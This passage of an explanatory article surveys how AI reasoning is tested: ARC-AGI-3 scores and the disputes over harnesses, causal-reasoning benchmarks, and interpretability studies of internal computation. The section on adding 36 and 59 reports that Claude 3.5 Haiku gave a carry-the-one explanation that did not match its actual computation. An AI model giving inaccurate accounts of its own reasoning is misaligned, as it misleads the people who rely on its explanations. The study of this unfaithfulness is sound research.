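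If the model's errors had been random, it would have solved all ten grids about 1 per cent of the time. So in some puzzles it clearly had a rule that works. In 70 per cent of them it got only some grids right, either because its rule didn't cover every case or because it misapplied a good one. Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the rules, so their numbers can't distinguish these causes. They also tested only open models, which are weaker than the best ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

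One of their side experiments illustrates Chollet's point about efficiency. They trained a network of 18 million weights, tiny by current standards, only on the examples in these puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24, it solved all ten in 58.3 per cent, far more than Qwen3.5-27B did with three. Much of the difficulty is in learning the rule from so few examples.

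### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to try things, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

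The designers avoided anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared programs that solve them. If one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. The 25 public games serve as a demonstration. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

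The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all.

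The scoring rule follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence. It counts the actions a player needs to complete each level on first contact with the game, exploration included, and compares them with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If people take ten actions to finish a level and the model takes a hundred, its score for that level is (10/100)², or 1 per cent. In practice the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, at which point a finished level would score 4 per cent. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

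The foundation revised the rule in April 2026. The baseline is now the median result among people who completed the level, such as third place out of five. A model that beats the baseline on one level earns a limited bonus, which can make up for a slower level but not an unfinished one.

Because of the squaring, a model that finishes every level of every ARC-AGI-3 game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25 per cent. People also average less than 100 per cent, since half of those who complete a level take more actions than the median and others never finish it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

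Systems that rely on trying everything did worse as soon as the organisers began scoring the number of actions. In the summer of 2025 a team from Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich, won a preview contest with a score of 12.58 per cent. Its system learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those. In an interview with Tim Scarfe, the team explained how this method's performance collapsed after the scoring changed.

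### From under 1 per cent to 99.9

At launch, the best language model on the private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next generation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1 per cent at first. Scores then rose very quickly.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the company's own memory features |
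|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns exist because of a dispute over what the test should measure.

In July, OpenAI researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple games. They found two causes in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so at most about forty frames fit. When OpenAI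 let the model keep its reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced a sixth as much output.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new figure with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's model had just scored. But Anthropic's score seems to come from the private games, which are harder, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

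ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up for all companies to compare them fairly. It had a good reason to be strict about harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers built for a few public games and then tried on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in a different game the model scored 0 with and without it. Much of the skill in such a system comes from the people who designed it, which is also why the foundation does not count scores on the public games. It released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying what human players did.

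Chollet then rejected harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that the settings and the cost are clear. This was in effect a concession to OpenAI, and the foundation has since published both kinds of score.

The standard harness measures how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down for later. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, measures the model together with the memory features its company sells with it. Harnesses built for the games measure what the model and the harness designers' ingenuity can do together. NVIDIA's harness, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got the same model to 95.35 per cent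 by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it.

The Provider Adapter seems the fairer test of whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules. Human players remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, while a model that loses its earlier thoughts has to work out the game again at every turn. The September results support this. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Its difficulty in the standard harness was apparently more with keeping track of the game than with understanding it.

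That difficulty is still a real limitation, since the standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to win. A model that took better notes would do better, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 per cent shows there was room to improve.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average 51.7 per cent fewer per level. The foundation had expected that even after models learned to finish the games, they would need much more trial and error than people. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly all or nothing, because once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

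The comparison counts only actions, so a model can compute for any length of time before each one. Astra's 99.9 per cent run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. The testers had little reason to save actions. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for every game they finished, so it made sense to try a move instead of thinking about it first. People penalised for each move would probably use fewer, but half the median number of actions is still a large margin.

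In the standard harness, Astra wrote notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. In one game, its plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists in order how to change the lengths of the parts with colours 8 and 10. In another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, that it carries nothing and which way it faces. Other notes list where on the grid to click for each operation.

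These notes are better evidence of the model's method than an ordinary chain of thought, which may have little to do with the answer. In the standard harness, they are the main thing the model carries from one turn to the next, so a wrong or useless note should lead to bad moves later. But the foundation chose the examples, and a tidy notation doesn't prove that the model derived every move from it.

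In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then programs for combat and patrolling guards. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to how a scientist would study the game, though the model and its tools produced the result together.

### The 2026 competition

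In the foundation's yearly competition, the winning systems are open source and run offline, so they can't use a company's model over the internet, and their computing is capped. Faisal reports the results, which came out on 4 December. Four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 per cent, up from the previous year's 24.03. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

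Faisal attributes the gains to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries in more detail. It uses an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model separately write and test programs meant to turn the first grid of a pair into the second. Another copy inspects the programs and revises the answers.

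For the games, the model guesses the rules, tries a few moves to check its guess, and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The system doesn't train any weights on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its text and files. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 per cent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many small improvements in design and training, none of them decisive.

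A system that writes the rule as a program can run it on the examples to check whether it reproduces them exactly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's system also did this in 2025. The check would not catch Claude's rule for the middle colour, which fits every example for the wrong reason.

The competition scores are weaker evidence about language models in general than Astra's results, because the entrants knew the format and spent months building systems for it. But the entrants' methods are open, so other researchers can remove one part at a time and see what it contributes, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Astra. Very small networks trained only on puzzles also did better than many people expected for their size. One with 76 million weights reached 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

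### What the games leave out

A high score on the private games is hard to explain by recall, because no copy of the solutions exists for the model to remember, and it has to discover both the rules and the goal as it plays. A system that relied on pattern completion alone should fail. Astra formed a working description of each game from a few moves and used it to finish the later levels.

Astra may have practiced on similar games, though. The training method that the foundation suspects was used for the grid puzzles would also work for games, since a program can easily check whether a player has won. A company could generate thousands of small games and train a model to explore them efficiently without outsiders knowing. If OpenAI did this, Astra's score would show that it is good at learning games of this sort, including ones with new mechanics, but would be much weaker evidence of how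 well it handles other unfamiliar problems.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also simpler than most things people need to learn about. They are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so the player never has to weigh noisy evidence. A player who sees a door open after pressing a key learns from that one observation what the key does in that situation, whereas a doctor who sees a patient recover after taking a drug learns much less, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

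Every game also has a fixed goal that somebody has already reached, and players can tell when they have completed a level. A researcher with an open question often doesn't know whether it has an answer, or what an answer would look like. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require players to come up with new ideas.

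## Tests of cause and effect

Players of ARC-AGI-3 games can find out what an action does by trying it, but most questions about causes have to be answered without experimenting. A doctor may have to work out what a treatment did using only the records of other doctors' patients, which don't say why those patients were treated. Tests of causal reasoning check whether a language model can do this or only repeats what its training text says about causes.

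### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what goes with what, such as how likely a storm is when the barometer is low, which Pearl writes as P(storm | low). The second, doing, covers the results of an action, such as how likely a storm is if somebody pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, which he writes as P(storm | do(low)). The third, imagining otherwise, covers what would have happened in a past case, such as whether a boat that sank in the storm would have survived in harbour.

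A century of weather records would show how well a low barometer reading predicts a storm, but not whether pushing the needle down would cause one. The low reading and the storm occur together because falling air pressure causes both, but a table of readings and storms doesn't show this. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) cites a more general theorem that no number of observations can establish what an action would do without assumptions about what causes what, which applies to people as well as machines.

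### The kidney-stone figures

A 1986 study compared two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery (treatment A) and a form of closed surgery (treatment B), with 350 patients for each. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) gives the counts by size of stone. The last column of the table comes from the calculation below it.

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients | Adjusted for size |
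|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) | 83% |
| B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 78% |

Treatment B did better overall, but treatment A did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because doctors mostly used A on large stones, which are harder to cure, and this lowered A's overall cure rate.

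Weighting A's success rates for small and large stones by the share of all patients with each size gives an estimate of the cure rate if everybody got A. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51 per cent) had small stones, so the estimate is 0.51 × 93 + 0.49 × 73, or about 83 per cent. The same calculation for B gives about 78 per cent. The calculation is correct only if stone size is the one thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of a cure, which the records can't show. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) recounts that Julious and Mullee, who pointed out the paradox in 1994, concluded that "randomised trials are therefore necessary to demonstrate any treatment effect."

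Questions about what would have happened otherwise are harder still. If B failed on a patient with a large stone, would A have worked? Of 100 patients with large stones, B cures about 69 and A about 73. If A cures everyone whom B cures, it would have cured only 4 of the 31 whom B fails. If the two treatments suit different people, it might have cured all 31. Even a perfect trial would show the same cure rates in both cases, because no patient gets both treatments.

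A language model could answer "A" to the kidney-stone question without doing any of this, because the case is a standard teaching example and the numbers 81 of 87 and 234 of 270 are enough to identify it. New numbers help only a little. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes new datasets in which a drug looks beneficial overall but harms patients in every age group, and a model that has memorised the lesson "look within the groups" would still answer correctly.

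A more revealing test would keep the numbers and change the story. Suppose doctors assign the treatments by lot, and the columns separate patients whose blood pressure was low or high a week *after* treatment. B then leaves far more patients with low blood pressure, and those patients do better. Lowering blood pressure is part of what B achieves, so adjusting for it would hide a benefit. The right answer is now B, at 83 per cent against 78 for A. A model that answers A both times has recognised Simpson's paradox without working out what causes what. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* includes related datasets, in which looking within groups creates a link between two unrelated things.

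### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues give the best-known argument that language models only recite. In their example, a scientist could infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, while a language model can get the same conclusion from a sentence on Wikipedia. The training text is full of such sentences, so a model that learns only which words go together will learn many correct causal answers. The theorem about observations does not rule this out, because the text already contains the assumptions the theorem requires. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only if it saw the fact in training and repeating it reduced its training error.

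Models often answer causal questions using knowledge from text. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which GPT-4 judged which of two variables causes the other and scored well above chance, relying on descriptions of mechanisms and timing like those in scientific text. Such knowledge is legitimate, and doctors also get most of theirs from books. But it doesn't help when nobody knows the answer yet, and it can mislead when the text is wrong. For this reason, *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) recommends that models help scientists with data and methods but never supply causal links themselves.

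Zečević and colleagues' own experiments contradict the strict version of the conjecture, however. They asked models about chains of invented things, such as whether Quab causes Wahrg if Quab causes Blaong and Blaong causes Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of six such questions right and GPT-4 got all six. No training text can have contained facts about Quab. GPT-4's only two errors in the test were among nine questions about real things, such as rising temperatures and melting poles, where it brought in outside knowledge that the questions had not asked for. But following a chain of two links is very easy, so a weaker version of the conjecture, that models recite whenever the inference gets difficult, remains open.

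### Causes from correlations

Corr2Cause, a harder test from the same year, has no real-world content. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question describes a closed system of two to six variables with names like A, B and C, lists which ones correlate and under what conditions, and ends with a causal claim. The model has to say whether the claim follows.

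A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal structure that fits the correlations. Suppose A, B and C all correlate with one another, but A and C become independent once B is known. A might cause B and B cause C, the chain might run the other way, or B might cause both A and C. All three structures fit, so "A directly causes B" does not follow. Now suppose A and C are independent but each correlates with B. In a closed system without hidden causes, the only structure that fits is one where A and C both cause B, so "A directly causes B" follows.

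About 15 per cent of the claims in the test set are valid, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" verdicts that are right with the share of valid claims that it finds. Always answering "valid" gives an F1 of 26, and GPT-4 scored 29. After further training on more than 200,000 examples, one smaller model scored 95. Its score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet, so it had evidently learned a lot about the wording.

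The GPT-4 score is now out of date. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that outlined a standard method, the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the link wherever two variables are independent or become so once others are known, and then works out the direction of each remaining link. o3-mini scored 66 and R1 scored 65. When each stage of the method had its own prompt, the scores rose to 84 and 80. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had also split the method into steps, and its gains in five models held up when the variables were renamed and the problems reworded.

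These results show models carrying out a causal procedure on meaningless variables, which a system that only repeated its training text could not do. They don't show that a model would have found the procedure without help. Supplying an algorithm made no difference on Apple's puzzles, and the contrast is probably due to length, since a system of six variables needs far fewer steps than a tower of eight disks. A test with more variables could check this, but the available one is flawed. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends Corr2Cause to 24 variables using only invalid claims, so a program that always answers "invalid" would get a perfect score.

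### Questions with computable answers

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and another team released in 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. A program picks a causal structure and a set of probabilities, turns them into a short story with a yes-or-no question, and computes the answer by formula. Some stories use nonsense words in place of nouns and others contradict common sense, so knowledge of the world should not help. Jin's team concluded that year that models might still be "far from reasoning reliably about causality."

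Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program and retested models from several generations. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| System | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
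| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8% | – |

GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 per cent on the original nonsense stories and 95.2 per cent on the ones that contradict common sense, so it was clearly not reciting facts about the world. But a model could still have learned patterns in how the program writes the questions, and invented nouns do not prevent that. The last row of the table shows the score of a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many small decision trees. It saw only surface features, such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and whether it contained words like "increase", yet it beat every model that answered directly.

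Clarke and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation. Copies of CLadder are common on the web, and they cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked. Four open models scored between 52 and 64 per cent before training on 2,000 examples, and above 80 per cent afterwards. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the opening of each question, which describes what causes what, the scores of five leading models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

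Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In many of the questions about the average effect of a treatment, the answer depends on which of the first two probabilities is larger. Comparing those two numbers is the correct calculation when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome, though Clarke and colleagues call it a shortcut. A solver can also often guess the missing causal structure from the story and from which probabilities are given. A few kinds of question don't depend on the numbers, so a good reasoner would answer those above chance without them.

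The forest also failed on counterfactuals in stories whose rules involve no chance. It scored 49 per cent on these, while GPT-5.5 scored 94 per cent with a chain of thought and 70 per cent without. GPT-5.5 was therefore not using the forest's features on these questions, and writing out the steps helped it a lot.

Two of the findings are harder to explain away. Across 100 runs, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but it was wrong nearly every time when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". It got a nearly identical question right only 8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 seems to have been answering directly in these runs, since it got 99 per cent of such questions right with a chain of thought. The fragility may therefore not extend to reasoning models. The other finding does include them. On *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with abstract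 variable names, every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, including GPT-5.6 Sol with a chain of thought, while the random forest scored 79 per cent.

If CLadder measured a general skill, some of it should have carried over to the test by Clarke and colleagues. Still, it is strange that every generation from GPT-3.5 onward scored at chance, because these models differ so much in other ways. The scores may be low because the test asked for one-word answers, or because the answer key follows conventions that a careful solver would not guess. Someone would have to work through a sample of the questions by hand to find out.

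### Questions that the data cannot settle

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies everything the solver needs. CLadder therefore can't test whether a model notices that the evidence does not support a causal claim. In the kidney-stone case, the model would have to notice that the records might omit something else that influenced the doctors.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this directly. A program invents a causal structure, a story and a table of data, and the model analyses the data by writing code. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the unmeasured permeability of the subsoil affects both. Economists often use something like the subsidy to estimate the effect of irrigation, because it changes how much farmers irrigate and has no other influence on erosion. Without further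 assumptions, though, it does not determine the average effect across all fields, and the model should say so.

All twelve models recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed in judging what the structure allowed them to conclude. The most common error was to claim that an effect could be worked out when it couldn't, usually because the story contained something like the subsidy. Several models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. One would expect this from a model that has learned to associate subsidies with a textbook method, although economists also often make the extra assumptions without stating them.

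GPT-6 Astra did much better. On tasks with a definite right answer, which could be that the question can't be settled, it scored 96 per cent on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90 per cent on a harder one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 and 65 per cent. The results stayed stable when the story and variable names changed but the causal structure did not. Astra was weak at stating how uncertain its numerical estimates were, and for that reason it came only fourth overall on the harder exam. All the models tended to give ranges that were too narrow.

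### Choosing the experiments

Someone who can intervene can rely less on assumptions. Psychologists study this with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a version with four objects, some of which are "nexioms". The machine turns on either when *any* nexiom is present or only when *all* of them are. The player chooses which objects to test and when to stop, then names the nexioms and the rule.

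The "all" rule is harder to discover than the "any" rule. If two of the four objects are nexioms and either one is enough, the player can find them by testing the objects one at a time. Under the "all" rule, each of those tests fails, and the player has to test pairs. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that language models, like adults, are biased towards "any" rules.

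| Player | Fully correct, "any" rule | Fully correct, "all" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models fall short of the top human players, but they define top players as those who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and used about as many tests when it succeeded. Its 24 trials per rule cover only six arrangements of the objects, so its exact success rate is uncertain. But it could not have learned from any text which objects were nexioms, and had to infer this from its own experiments.

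*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding test, uses invented equations that connect a crystal's properties, such as temperature and radiation, to its resonance frequency. The model sees past measurements, changes properties of one crystal to see what happens, and then predicts the frequency of another. It also has to state which properties cause which.

Given only past measurements of six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted 92 per cent of the frequencies correctly but scored 0.47 out of 1 for the causal structure. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent and its structure score rose to 0.80. Yang and colleagues interpret the first result as a gap between prediction and understanding, but an ideal scientist would have a similar gap, because different causal structures can produce the same measurements and predicting the frequency doesn't require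 choosing between them. The rise to 0.80 is the better evidence, because it shows that the model learned something from its experiments that it could not have learned from the past measurements.

The failures in CausaLab are more worrying. Models left about half of the permitted experiments unused in runs that ended in a wrong answer, and they often settled on equations that contradicted measurements they already had. Making GPT-5-mini check its equations against its data once before answering raised its success on four-variable problems from 48 to 60 per cent. The models tested predate GPT-6, and the best of them solved only 64 per cent of problems with seven variables.

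### Telling recall from inference

A competent doctor uses both memory and inference. She remembers that large stones are harder to cure and infers from this how to read the table. A test therefore has to control where the premises come from. If the question states them, or the model has to find them by experiment, the answer should follow from those premises even when they contradict common knowledge. Questions about invented things such as nexioms work well for this.

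The test also has to guard against models that answer by recalling the question's form. *CausalFlip* (2026) pairs questions that are worded alike but have different causal answers, so a model that relies on resemblance to earlier examples is led to the wrong answer. The two versions of the kidney-stone table would work in the same way. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the program that writes the questions private, or at least comparing every model with a simple one trained on the public examples. That comparison is easy to run, and it would have shown early on that a model can score 87 per cent on CLadder without causal reasoning.

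The code of both CausalDS and CausaLab is public, which lets other researchers check the results but also makes it easy to train models on practice problems, as companies may have done for the ARC tests. GPT-6 Astra was tested on CausalDS soon after the benchmark appeared, so its scores are better evidence of inference than the same scores would be for a model trained a year later.

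## What happens inside a model and in its written steps

All the tests described so far infer a model's method from its answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine the computation itself, because they can record every number the network produces on the way to an answer, but those numbers are hard to interpret. The chain of thought is easy to read, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

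### Reading and altering a network's signals

Researchers often use a probe to find out what a transformer's lists of numbers for each token contain. They keep the network's weights fixed, collect its lists for thousands of examples, and train a very simple classifier to predict some fact from them, such as whether the network has already computed a particular quantity. If the classifier does well, but much worse on a network with random weights, the lists contain that fact in an accessible form.

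A probe can detect a fact that the network doesn't use, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. To test whether the network uses the fact, researchers remove a signal, strengthen it or replace it with one from a different run, then run the remaining layers and check whether the output changes as expected. Researchers did this when they flipped a square inside the Othello network.

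Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a network are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a stand-in for part of the model (described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*). It has 30 million artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match something a person would recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. For each prompt, the team traced how features affected one another and the answer. The stand-in copies the original imperfectly and reuses its attention patterns without explaining them, so a trace is only a hypothesis. The team tested these hypotheses by altering the corresponding signals in the real model.

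Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation with the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from that quarter. A person needs a few hours to understand one trace, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

### A question with a hidden middle step

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence in training. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

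The interventions supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and replaced the Texas features in the original run with the California features from the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would have been no intermediate Texas step to replace.

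But the trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The two-step computation and this shortcut ran side by side and favoured the same answer, so a single correct answer can come from a mixture of reasoning and recall. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind in almost every prompt they investigated.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a larger test on newer models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. They can then list the words whose patterns are most active at any layer. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the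 prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They did the same with 50 questions of this kind, replacing the hidden middle step with a random alternative from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the new middle step in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

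Replacing the "spider" pattern took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than replacing the answer directly, so the model apparently represented the spider before the number of legs. If the spider pattern had already included a trace of "8", replacing it could have changed the answer without a second step, but both replacements should then have worked at the same depth. Longer calculations also unfolded in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5's layers reached 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end, as one would expect from the limit on dependent steps in a single pass.

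The trials in which the answer did not change are harder to interpret. The model may have used a shortcut, or the method, which covers only concepts that fit in a single token, may have missed the signal the model used. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 types of question, and the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been faint, and swaps of numbers succeeded least often. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or their method fails to detect them.

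*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes removing the ten most active of these patterns at every token, apart from the words the model was about to write. In the most severe version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost nothing. Scores on MMLU, a public set of exam questions, hardly changed, and the model could still tell positive texts from negative ones about as well as before. Together the patterns account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. So a model can do well on a multiple-choice exam with hardly any of this step-by-step computation, which makes such scores poor evidence that it reasons in steps.

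### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One route estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "the sum ends in 5". The model combined the two results and answered 95.

This differs from how schools teach addition, but it is valid if the estimate is close enough, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within four of 92. The same last-digit feature was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so that volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model can therefore reuse the feature in very different texts, which fits a general procedure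 better than it fits memorized sums or a shortcut tied to one kind of question. The experiment does not show whether the estimate stays close enough for numbers with many digits.

When the team asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the trace matched this. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do sums through the adjustment of its weights in training.

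### Models trained only on sums

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on nothing but invented word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. A program made up relations such as "the number of each Salt Marsh's Manatee equals 3 more than each Manatee's Ileum", put them in random order and asked for one quantity. Arithmetic wraps round at 23 to keep the numbers small, so 21 + 18 is 16. The harder set has at least 90 trillion solution patterns, far more than a network of about 100 million weights could store, and the team kept the test patterns out of the training data.

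The models solved 99 per cent of new problems of the length they had trained on. They also solved most problems longer than any in training (for example, 20 to 23 operations after training on at most 15), which is hard to explain by resemblance to the training problems alone.

Ye and colleagues then looked at how the models solved the problems. If X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X, Y is X + 2 and the question is about Y, a solver can skip E. The models almost always skipped such quantities. They seemed to have identified the necessary ones before they began to write, since a probe at the end of the question could pick these out with at least 95 per cent accuracy on nearly all problem lengths. When a model did calculate something unnecessary, the probe had already wrongly marked it as necessary in between half and five-sixths of cases. Extra layers helped more than extra size. A 16-layer network beat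 a 4-layer one that was twice as large, probably because working out what is needed before writing anything takes many steps that depend on one another.

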